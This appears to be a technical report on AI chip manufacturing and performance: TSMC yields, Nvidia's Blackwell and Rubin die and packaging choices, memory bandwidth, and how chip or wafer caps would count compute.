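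The later entries are comparisons without numbers. The N3E entry comes from Shilov (2024), in *TSMC*, and the N2 entry from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. The Tom's Hardware article describes a chart that runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after, in which defect density drops steeply on every node as production ramps up. In April 2026, with N2 in production, TSMC still claimed faster yield learning than on 3 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026).

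Much of the improvement comes from fewer production steps and more manufacturing experience. Each step can add defects, and Cutress suggests that N5 did well partly because one exposure with extreme ultraviolet light can replace four with the older technology. TSMC says that large volumes and a wide variety of products help it find and correct problems faster. A cap on AI chips would therefore do little to slow yield learning, at least on nodes where phone and PC chips fill most of the wafers, as they did in 2025.

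TSMC's first 3 nm process used about 25 layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, almost double the number on N5, and SemiAnalysis described it as challenging to yield. TSMC relaxed the design for a later version, N3E, giving up some transistor density for an easier process.

Each successful node seems to reach about the same defect density at the same age. If so, yield has little effect on comparisons between GPU generations at the same stage of production. It is then fair to assume equal yields from the V100 to the H100, although TSMC's figures do not cover the V100's 12 nm process. Comparing a new chip's first wafers with an old chip's last ones would understate the growth in compute per wafer.

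These densities may not apply to GPUs. The first N5 products were phone processors, with much smaller dies. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* (2019) notes that TSMC had begun to report defect densities separately for mobile chips and for high-performance dies of 250 mm² and above. Cutress does not say which group his figures describe. Nvidia's 4N is also a customised process, and TSMC has published no defect density for it.

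Even less is known about sellable yields, which neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, based on chip specifications, analysts and press reports. For an H100-sized die, that range must include salvage, because a fault-free yield of 85% would need a D0 of 0.02, less than a quarter of the best value that TSMC has given for N7. With salvage, the rough model above gives 52 to 85% for defect densities between 0.1 and 0.2. This is close to Epoch AI's range but only weakly supports it, because the model's repairable share is a guess.

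Press reports often give a yield without the die size, which makes the yield hard to interpret. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) mentions reports that Samsung's 2 nm yield had reached about 55%. Under the Poisson model, that yield means a poor D0 of 0.6 defects per cm² if the die is 100 mm², but an excellent 0.07 if it is as large as the H100's.

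### Losses in packaging

TSMC tests dies before it packages them, so the only further losses come from packaging itself. Without the test, at a die yield of 72%, only 52% of chips with two compute dies would have two good ones.

Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the packaging process, so moving from the bottom of that range to the top would add only 4% to the number of finished chips. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which began with lower yields. Epoch AI writes that a mask change resolved the problem by late 2024, but gives no yield from before the change.

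A mask carries the pattern that the lithography machine projects, so a new mask can correct an error in the design. This differs from lowering defect density, because a design error can affect every copy of a chip, however clean the factory is, and correcting it can raise yield in a single step. The correction helps only the wafers that TSMC exposes afterwards, so finished chips benefit months later. Someone who saw only Blackwell's output around the end of 2024 could mistake such a step for a fast and lasting trend.

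In Epoch AI's model, CoWoS-L yields improve through 2025 but stay below those of CoWoS-S. TSMC has since given more favourable figures. According to Chang and Chao, a TSMC vice president said in May 2026 that the yield of its largest CoWoS package, which has an area of 5.5 reticles (about 4,700 mm²), was above 98%. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports a claim from August that some products had reached 99%. If these figures are right, packaging yield has almost no room left to improve.

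Packaging yield could fall as packages grow. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. If failures scale with area, a packaging process that yields 98% at 5.5 reticles would yield about 95% at 14.

### How much more a wafer can give, and when

The gain within a generation depends mainly on how early in the node's life the chip arrives. For an H100-sized die that enters production when D0 is 0.2, the fall to 0.1 increases sellable dies per wafer by 18 to 38%. TSMC reached about 0.1 on both N7 and N5 within the first year. TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) dates the start of N7 to April 2018, two years before Nvidia announced the A100. The gap between N5 and the H100 was similar. *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reported that by June 2021, more than a year before the H100 shipped in volume, N5's yields were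 better than those of the 7 nm family had ever been.

A GPU that starts at a D0 of 0.1 has less to gain. If defect density halves again to 0.05, lower than any value TSMC has published, sellable output rises by another 8 to 18%. That is 3 to 7% a year over the two and a half years between the A100 and the H100, compared with 59% a year for peak performance per chip. Going from the bottom to the top of Epoch AI's range would multiply output by 1.7, but this is an outer bound for all advanced dies and probably far more than one GPU gains after launch.

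Yield eventually stops improving. In 2019, little more than a year after N7 entered production, WikiChip Fuse wrote that its defect density had levelled off at about the level of earlier nodes. Removing every remaining defect from a process with a defect density of 0.1 would add 18 to 38% to sellable output. The improvement starts over with a new node, but not with a refinement of an existing one. Frumusanu reported that N4, a refinement of N5, began with roughly the yields that N5 had already reached. The B200, made on a 4 nm process from the same family, probably had little left to gain from fewer defects when it launched.

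Better yields could also make each chip faster, if Nvidia switched on the spare SMs. The Next Platform expected this for the V100 and estimated a gain of 5%, but Larkin's slides from December 2018 still listed 80 active SMs. The H200 uses the same die as the H100 and has the same peak performance, so Nvidia apparently left the H100's spares off too, and seems to have preferred making more chips to making faster ones.

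A cap on chips would reverse that preference. If wafers were plentiful and each chip used up part of a quota, chipmakers would profit from selling only the best dies with everything switched on. At the same clock speed, this would raise peak performance by 5% for the V100, 9% for the H100 and 19% for the A100, though power limits might reduce the gain. Chipmakers would also discard many more dies. The gain is available only once, but a regulator who sets a chip quota from the published specifications would miss it.

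A cap on wafers would give designers a reason to make dies smaller. At a D0 of 0.1, with the same repairable share, a wafer of 400 mm² dies gives 21 to 31% more sellable silicon than a wafer of 814 mm² dies. A little over a tenth comes from wasting less of the edge and the rest from better yield. At a D0 of 0.2 the advantage is 31 to 55%, so small dies are most useful early in a node's life, when defects are more common. They gain less from later process improvements because fewer of them fail to begin with.

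Part of this advantage disappears in practice. Two small dies that replace a large one need extra circuits to communicate, and these take up area without adding to peak performance. A smaller die also has fewer SMs, so it loses a larger share of its performance when a pair of them is switched off.

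## Blackwell and Rubin, 2024 to 2026: more silicon in each chip

Nvidia's previous three generations had a single compute die per chip. Blackwell, which began to ship in volume around the end of 2024, has two dies of about the same size in one package. The B200, its standard version, has about 2.3 times the H100's dense 16-bit peak per chip but only about 1.14 times per die. From the V100 to the H100, a cap on chips would have loosened at the same rate as a cap on wafers, but from the H100 to the B200 it would have loosened much faster.

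Rubin, which Nvidia began to ship in August 2026, also has two compute dies, so its gain over Blackwell is the same per chip as per die. The number format matters more for Rubin. Its peak compute is 1.8 times the B200's at 16 bits, but 3.9 times at 8 bits.

### Blackwell: a second die on the same process family

TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process and Blackwell on 4NP. Both belong to the 5 nm family, so Nvidia could not get much denser transistors from a new node, and the reticle limit ruled out a much larger die.

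*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a presentation for Nvidia at the Hot Chips conference, gives the combined area of the two dies as more than 1,600 mm². It also explains that Nvidia makes a die as large as the reticle allows before adding another because circuits on the same die can communicate more densely, with less delay and less energy.

| | H100 SXM | B200 (standard server board) | GB200, per chip | B300 in GB300, per chip | Rubin |
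|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 4NP | N3P (3 nm) |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors, billion | 80 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Power limit, W | 700 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | not listed |
| Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| The same per compute die | 989 | 1,125 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Dense 8-bit peak | 1,979 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
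| Dense 4-bit peak | none | 9,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |

The GB200 board combines one Grace CPU with two Blackwell GPUs, which together contain four compute dies. These GPUs have the same silicon as the B200, but a higher power limit lets them run about 11% faster. The 16-bit figures for the GB200 and B300 are half of Nvidia's 8-bit figures, because Blackwell's tensor cores do half as many multiply-adds per cycle at 16 bits as at 8.

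The gain from the H100 to the B200 splits into two factors:

2.3 ≈ 2 (dies per chip) × 1.14 (FLOP/s per die)

Each Blackwell SM does 4,096 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, twice as many as an H100 SM. But a Blackwell die has only 80 SMs, while the H100's die has 144. With every SM switched on, a Blackwell die does 327,680 multiply-adds per cycle, 11% more than the H100 die's 294,912. Transistors per die rose by 30%, from 80 to 104 billion. Some of the extra transistors went into features that don't raise the 16-bit peak, such as circuits for 4- and 6-bit numbers and a decompression engine.

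The B200's two dies share a power limit of 1,000 W, or 500 W each, compared with 700 W for the H100's single die (these limits also cover the memory in the package). Each B200 die has 14% higher peak FLOP/s than the H100 on 29% less power, so peak FLOP/s per watt rose by a factor of 1.6. Blackwell's design improved more than the gain per die suggests, but only the 14% would count under a cap on wafers.

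Suppose a regulator had fixed production at a million chips a year when the H100 was current. A million H100s have a combined peak of about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A million B200s have a combined peak of 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but they need two million good dies and so about twice as many wafers. If the regulator had instead fixed the number of wafers at the number needed for a million H100s, Nvidia could have made only about half a million B200s, with a combined peak of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Peak 8-bit performance rose in the same proportion, so the result is the same.

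This calculation assumes equal yields and equally large dies. The exact size of a Blackwell die makes little difference, because it lies between 800 mm² and the reticle limit of 858 mm², which gives 60 to 65 gross dies per wafer, compared with 63 for the H100. Early packaging losses made Blackwell's figures somewhat worse in its first months.

### How two dies work as one GPU

The two dies meet along one edge, where a link called NV-HBI (High-Bandwidth Interface) carries 10 terabytes per second, or 5 in each direction. Blackwell's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second in total, about 4 from the stacks beside each die. The link is therefore fast enough for one die to read the other die's memory at full speed. Two H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, at 0.9 terabytes per second, less than a tenth of NV-HBI's speed.

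The link is also coherent, so when an SM on one die changes a number in memory, SMs on the other die read the new value without the program copying it across. According to NVIDIA, the dies share a level-2 cache and appear as a single device in CUDA, its programming platform. A programmer can start a matrix multiplication on a B200 the same way as on an H100, and the hardware spreads the work over both dies. With two separate GPUs, the program would have to divide the matrices and exchange partial results.

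Nvidia claims that the link between the two dies does not reduce performance. Data from the far die still travels farther, but the two dies work enough like one processor that selling them as one chip is reasonable. If a quota counts packages and software treats two dies as one GPU, a chipmaker has little reason to sell dies separately.

### B300: more 4-bit arithmetic from the same transistors

The B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is made on the same process as the B200 and has the same number of dies and transistors. But its peak dense 4-bit throughput is 15,000 trillion operations per second, 1.5 times that of the chips in the GB200. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, Nvidia made room for more 4-bit units by cutting back units for higher-precision arithmetic.

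Nvidia probably cut mainly 64-bit units, which neural networks do not need. Its more recent GPUs emulate much of their 64-bit matrix arithmetic with several passes through lower-precision units, according to Nvidia's description of the Rubin platform.

The 8-bit peak stayed at 5,000 trillion operations per second and the 16-bit peak at about 2,500 trillion, because the additional units multiply only 4-bit numbers. To raise the 16-bit peak as well, Nvidia would have needed more transistors, a faster clock or further cuts elsewhere.

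Even at 4 bits, the gain disappears if the comparison uses sparse peaks, which are 20,000 trillion operations per second for both Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Sparsity doubles the dense figure on Blackwell but adds only a third on Blackwell Ultra.

How much the B300 adds in practice depends on how much work developers can do at 4 bits. At 16 bits, replacing a year's quota of GB200 chips with B300s would add no compute. Nvidia's evidence is encouraging for inference. In Tirumala and Wong's test, a language model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at both 16 and 4 bits, and a 15-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 at 16 bits and 64.5 at 4. This is a single test by the company that sells the chips, and it does not show that a model can be trained at 4 bits.

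### Rubin: a new node, and a split between 16 and 8 bits

With Rubin, Nvidia moved to TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of the two compute dies at around 800 mm². Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on roughly the same area, so the increase came from higher transistor density, as it had from the V100 to the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports nearly $20 billion in revenue from the Rubin platform in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026.

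NVIDIA specifies a dense peak for each Rubin GPU of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. The 8-bit peak is 4.4 times the 16-bit peak, whereas on the H100 and B200 it was double, following the rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

| Gain in dense peak | 16-bit, per chip | 16-bit, per compute die | 8-bit, per chip | 8-bit, per compute die |
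|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 | 1.14 | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| H100 to Rubin | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

Measured against the faster chips in the GB200, Rubin's gains are 1.6 times at 16 bits and 3.5 times at 8 bits. An unofficial analysis, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, splits the 3.5-fold gain, which is the same at 4 bits, into three factors:

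3.5 = 1.4 (SMs, from 160 to 224) × 2 (multiply-adds per SM per cycle) × 1.25 (clock)

Nvidia gives the same number of SMs, but the clock speed is valley.town's estimate. If the tensor cores had also doubled in width at 16 bits, the 16-bit peak would be close to 9,000 trillion operations per second. The increases in SM count and clock speed alone give 4,400 trillion, not far from Nvidia's figure of 4,000 trillion. Nvidia seems to have widened the tensor cores only for 8-bit and shorter numbers and left their 16-bit width almost unchanged. The 16-bit peak therefore grew only about as fast as the transistor count.

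The 8-bit gain would be the better guide if developers ran nearly everything at 8 bits. But even a modest share of 16-bit work holds back the overall speedup, because it takes up a large part of the running time. For a task with a share p of its operations at 8 bits and the rest at 16, the time at peak speed is proportional to

(1 − p) / (16-bit peak) + p / (8-bit peak)

With half the operations at 8 bits, Rubin is 2.2 times as fast as the B200, much closer to the 16-bit gain of 1.8 than to the 8-bit gain of 3.9. With 90% at 8 bits, it is 3.2 times as fast. Nvidia projects that training a very large model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs, which implies that each chip is four times as fast. That exceeds the increase in peak speed at any dense format, so the projected gain must also come from faster memory and links or from shorter numbers.

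The choice of number format also affects Rubin's H100-equivalents and its TPP under the export rules. One Rubin chip equals 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits, so it counts for more than twice as much under Epoch AI's 8-bit convention as it would at 16 bits. Its TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits. The export rules use the highest figure, so Rubin's TPP is 3.9 times the B200's, in line with the 8-bit gain.

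Nvidia advertises a still larger improvement, up to five times Blackwell's inference performance. This compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity to Blackwell's 10,000 trillion without it, both at 4 bits. The gain is 3.5 times if neither peak includes sparsity and 2.5 times if both do. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that most models can use the new form of sparsity without changes or retraining. If that is true in practice, sparse peaks will deserve more attention than they did for earlier chips.

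Nvidia's specifications list no power limit for a Rubin chip. They list 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW data centre, or 2,500 W per GPU. That figure includes a share of the CPUs, network and other equipment, so it is not comparable to the B200's 1,000 W. At Hot Chips 2026, Nvidia presented Rubin's headline performance for a 100 MW site. It expects smoother power draw and other changes to the system to let the same power supply run up to 40% more GPUs, which would raise a data centre's output without changing the chips.

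The gain per compute die also leaves out some of the silicon in each GPU. According to valley.town, Nvidia moved the circuits that connect Rubin to other chips onto separate small dies, which frees space on the compute dies for more SMs. Nvidia's specifications list 12 chips in each Rubin GPU, including the memory. Two are compute dies and eight are memory stacks, so the other two are probably these connection dies. Whoever sets a cap on wafers would have to decide whether to count the connection dies. If they are not counted, designers could raise compute per counted wafer by moving other functions off the compute dies.

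### What Nvidia counts as a GPU

A legal limit on "GPUs" would need its own definition of the term, because Nvidia has switched between counting packages and counting dies. Tirumala and Wong describe Blackwell as two GPUs merged into one, and Nvidia named its 2024 rack the GB200 NVL72 after the 72 packages it contains.

At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia announced that from Rubin onward it would count each die as a GPU, rather than each package. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI hardware, writes that the first Rubin rack therefore became the NVL144, although it still had 72 packages. Nvidia counted the same way for Rubin Ultra, the planned successor with four dies per package. Wccftech's *NVIDIA unveils development on Kyber scaling up to 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs* quotes the company's description of Kyber, its new rack design, as a platform of 576 GPUs, which would have contained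 144 packages.

By January 2026, Nvidia had gone back to counting GPUs by package. It now sells the Rubin rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72 and describes two compute dies as one GPU in its specifications.

| Rack name | When Nvidia used it | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | from 2024 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | from January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
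| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | March 2026 | 144 | 576 as announced |

The name NVL144 has thus been used for racks with 144 dies and for racks with 576. NVL576 has also changed meaning. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe it as a system of several racks.

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* makes the same kind of mistake. It attributes 208 billion transistors to a single Blackwell die, but that is the total for the chip's two dies.

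If a rule allowed a million GPUs without defining the term, a manufacturer could take it to mean a million Rubin packages, or half a million if each of the two compute dies in a package counts as a GPU. With four dies per package, the two readings would differ by a factor of four. Counting packages is easier to check at the point of sale, but the permitted silicon grows whenever designers add a die to the package. Counting compute dies closes that loophole, because the reticle limit caps the size of each die, but it penalises designers who use several small dies instead of one large one.

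Nvidia's products make the boundary harder to draw. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq accelerators, specialised for fast inference, to work alongside Rubin. It calls them LPUs, so a limit on "GPUs" might not cover them, while under a limit on AI chips each could count the same as a Rubin.

### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia usually releases a new architecture every two years, with an updated version in between. Rubin Ultra, the update planned for 2027, was to double the silicon again. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* gives Rubin Ultra's original specification as four reticle-sized dies and up to 100,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. That is twice Rubin's advertised 50,000 trillion, so all of the gain would have come from the extra dies.

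Nvidia still presented this design in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes four compute dies per package, and Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) gives the size of each die as 800 mm².

Within weeks, reports contradicted it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reported on 1 April that foundry plans were still based on two dies. At the end of June, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relayed an unofficial report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version, which would leave Rubin Ultra about half as powerful as planned. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* also blames packaging problems.

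Nvidia has not confirmed the change. In July 2026, responding to a separate report that the Kyber rack would slip to 2028, it said, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026) noted that this could refer either to the original plan or to one Nvidia had already revised. In November the company again said that its roadmap was on track. The two-die version is more likely, since reports from April to August agree on it, but some of them may rely on the same sources.

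The choice between two and four dies in Rubin Ultra matters much more for a cap on chips than for a cap on wafers. If Rubin Ultra has two dies much like Rubin's, its 16-bit peak will stay near 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, and a chip quota will hardly loosen in 2027. With four, the same quota would permit twice as much computing power. TrendForce reported that TSMC's planned wafer volume had not changed, so the two-die design would spread the same number of dies over twice as many packages as the four-die design, with the same total computing power.

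Nvidia plans to follow Rubin Ultra with Feynman in 2028, and intends to stack dies on top of each other in the new chip. Stacking adds silicon without making the package wider. If Nvidia stacks compute dies, computing power per package could rise sharply again, and an inspector could no longer count the dies by looking at the package from above.

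## Memory and links between chips, 2017 to 2026

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only when memory and other chips supply data fast enough. From the V100 to Rubin, the dense 16-bit peak of Nvidia's flagship rose 32-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 24-fold and the bandwidth of its links to other chips 12-fold. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than the 16-bit peak until the H100, but has grown faster since. For some workloads, above all AI agents with long contexts, the usefulness of chips has recently grown faster than their peak FLOP/s.

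### The roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. A chip can calculate and fetch at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. The roofline model expresses this as

**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line climbs and then runs flat at the peak, like the edge of a roof. The corner is the ridge point:

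**ridge point = peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth**

The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, divided by its memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, gives 295 operations per byte. A task that performs 100 operations per byte can reach at most 335 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of the peak, and extra arithmetic units would not speed it up.

Large matrix multiplications lie well above the ridge point. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. At 16 bits, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is n/3 operations per byte. On an H100, this reaches the ridge point when n is about 900, and the matrices used in training large models usually have thousands of rows.

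| | V100 | A100 | H100 SXM | H200 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at launch, GB | 16 | 40 | 80 | 141 | 180 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 1.56 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |
| Ridge point at 16 bits, operations per byte | 139 | 201 | 295 | 206 | 281 | 182 |
| Ridge point at 8 bits | none | 401 | 591 | 412 | 563 | 795 |
| NVLink bandwidth per chip, GB/s | 300 | 600 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
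| Chips in a standard NVLink group | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 or 72 | 72 |

The memory and link figures are Nvidia's specifications, and the NVLink figures are totals for both directions. The later 80 GB A100 had faster memory, which lowered its 16-bit ridge point to 153.

### Generating text for one user and for many

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must read all its parameters for each one. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 60 GB and needs about 60 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

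With a single user, an H100 needs 17.9 milliseconds to read the 60 GB and only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. An operator can put them to work by serving many users together. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for every user's next token, so a larger batch of users adds arithmetic but no further reading of parameters. For a batch of B users, one step takes

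max(60 GB ÷ memory bandwidth, B × 60 billion ÷ peak FLOP/s)

The two terms are equal when B equals the ridge point, because each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per user. Memory bandwidth limits an H100's speed below 295 users, and arithmetic limits it above that.

| Tokens per second, all users together | 1 user | 512 users |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 56 | 16,500 |
| H200 | 80 | 16,500 |
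| B200 | 133 | 37,500 |
| Rubin | 367 | 66,700 |

The H200's faster memory helps a single user but not a batch of 512 users. From the B200 to Rubin, speed rises by a factor of 2.75 for the single user, matching the increase in memory bandwidth, but by only 1.8 for the large batch, matching the increase in peak 16-bit compute. With the H100's memory, the B200 would have been no faster than the H100 for a single user, despite its second die.

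Real systems also keep a KV cache for each user, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Each user's cache must be read separately, whereas one read of the parameters can serve many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes these caches in a worked example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 tokens.

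The work has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic and little memory traffic. In the second, decoding, it writes the answer token by token, and memory is the bottleneck. Operators can overlap them by running one batch's prefill on the arithmetic units that another batch's decoding leaves idle. The time for a batch of B users is then about

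max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds,

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is memory traffic. With 100 users, memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic 150, so the arithmetic units are busy for about a sixth of the time. The terms meet at 869 users, and beyond that a larger batch produces no more tokens per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users, since the arithmetic in prefill grows faster than the length of the prompt.

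These times assume that the hardware reaches its data-sheet speeds. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. This raises the effective ridge point by a factor of 2.2, so memory limits real systems more often than the table of ridge points suggests. Part of the apparent bandwidth shortfall comes from time spent on the links between chips, which the model does not represent separately.

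### Whether memory still falls behind

In its 2023 study of accelerators, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth had doubled every 4.1 years and memory capacity every 4, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic. Hardware engineers call this gap the memory wall. If arithmetic and bandwidth had kept growing at those rates, the ridge point would have doubled every 5.2 years, and a 2026 chip would need about 3.3 times as many operations per byte as the V100. Rubin's 16-bit ridge point is only 1.3 times the V100's and is the second lowest in the table.

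| Doubling time, years | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100 | 2.6 | 1.7 | not comparable |
| H100 to Rubin | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The older finding therefore had the direction right up to 2022, but Nvidia's flagships improved faster than the accelerators in Epoch AI's sample, probably because the most expensive chips get the newest memory. After 2022 the order reversed at 16-bit precision.

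The 6.6-fold increase in bandwidth from the H100 to Rubin came from having 1.6 times as many active memory stacks, each 4.1 times as fast. The wider two-die package made it possible to go from five active stacks to eight. Much of the gain in speed per stack came with Rubin's HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, which has twice as many data lines per stack as the HBM3E on the B200. AMD's MI455X, which also uses HBM4, has a similar peak bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*.

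The memory wall remains at 8 bits. An 8-bit parameter takes one byte instead of two, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at a batch size of half the 8-bit ridge point, which is 296 users for the H100, 281 for the B200 and 398 for Rubin. Nvidia widened Rubin's tensor cores for short numbers by more than it sped up the memory, so a developer who runs everything at 8 bits will find it harder to keep a Rubin busy than a B200.

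Sales figures agree with the 16-bit comparison. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and their total computing power by a factor of 3.4. Bandwidth per unit of computing power is therefore rising by about 20% a year, whereas the 2023 trends implied a fall of about 12% a year.

Memory bandwidth per compute die rose from 3.35 TB/s on the H100 to 11 TB/s on Rubin, a factor of 3.3, while peak 16-bit compute per die only doubled. A cap on logic wafers would not directly limit this growth in bandwidth, because memory factories make HBM on separate wafers.

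### Links between chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so several chips each hold a part and exchange intermediate results at every step. Nvidia's chips do this over NVLink within a server or rack, and over an ordinary data-centre network, which is much slower, beyond it.

NVLink bandwidth per chip has doubled about every two and a half years since the V100, more slowly than either memory bandwidth or peak FLOP/s. It fell behind mostly before 2022. The V100 could do 417 16-bit operations for each byte it exchanged over NVLink, while the H100 and Rubin can each do about 1,100.

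The larger change was in the number of chips linked together, which Nvidia raised from 8 to 72 by extending NVLink across the GB200 rack. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm, cites measurements by SemiAnalysis in which a B200 running the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated 941 tokens per second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. The rack's higher power limit raises peak speed by only 11%, so nearly all of the 4.4-fold gain must come from the links and the software that uses them.

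The reason is that DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and different tokens need different parameters. A large batch still has to read nearly all of them, but each parameter is used for only about one user in 18. To keep the arithmetic units of B200s busy at 8 bits, the batch therefore has to be 18 times as large as for an ordinary model, or about 5,100 users. In an eight-chip server, each chip would have to hold the caches of almost 640 users. With 72 chips, each would hold about 70. Peak FLOP/s per chip is nearly the same in both systems, and a quota would count their chips alike.

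### Utilisation in training

Training involves large matrix multiplications, so memory bandwidth matters less and developers can use more of the chip's peak FLOP/s. Well-optimised training runs usually use 35 to 50% of the peak for the model's own arithmetic, and poorly optimised ones much less.

In published results for large language models, the share of peak speed that chips sustained rose from the V100 to the A100, then fell with the H100. Nvidia sustained about 29 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 512 V100s in 2019, or 24% of peak. In 2021 it reached 163 trillion per A100, or 52%, with a trillion-parameter model. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model at about 400 trillion per H100, or roughly 40%. By these figures, sustained speed rose 14-fold from the V100 to the H100, while peak speed rose 7.9-fold. From the A100 to the H100, sustained speed rose 2.5-fold and peak speed 3.2-fold.

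The first of these comparisons mostly reflects improvements in training software after 2019. The second is more informative about the hardware, and it is close to the factor of 2.7 in Dally's benchmark results after removing software gains. In Nvidia's first submissions to the MLPerf training benchmark, a Blackwell B200 trained models 2 to 2.2 times as fast as an H100, slightly less than the 2.3-fold rise in peak FLOP/s. Usable FLOP/s in training have probably grown a little more slowly than peak FLOP/s from one chip to the next, with software making up the difference over the following years.

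Software can still raise a chip's usable speed. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that tuning alone raised Nvidia's results by 20 to 85%, depending on the model, and AMD's by about 20%. Inference results can improve even more. Between February and May 2026, according to Wing VC, three changes to an open-source program made AMD's MI355X nineteen times as fast at serving one model.

### The Inference Performance Index

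AI agents, such as programs that write and test code over many steps, load a chip differently because each step adds a little text to a long history that the model has already processed. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* notes that the cached share of the context approaches 100% as the session goes on. The chip then has little prefill to do, but it must still read the whole cache to generate each new token.

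On 9 November 2026, Li (2026) presented the Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once. The workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The result depends on memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links between chips and support for short number formats, as well as on peak speed.

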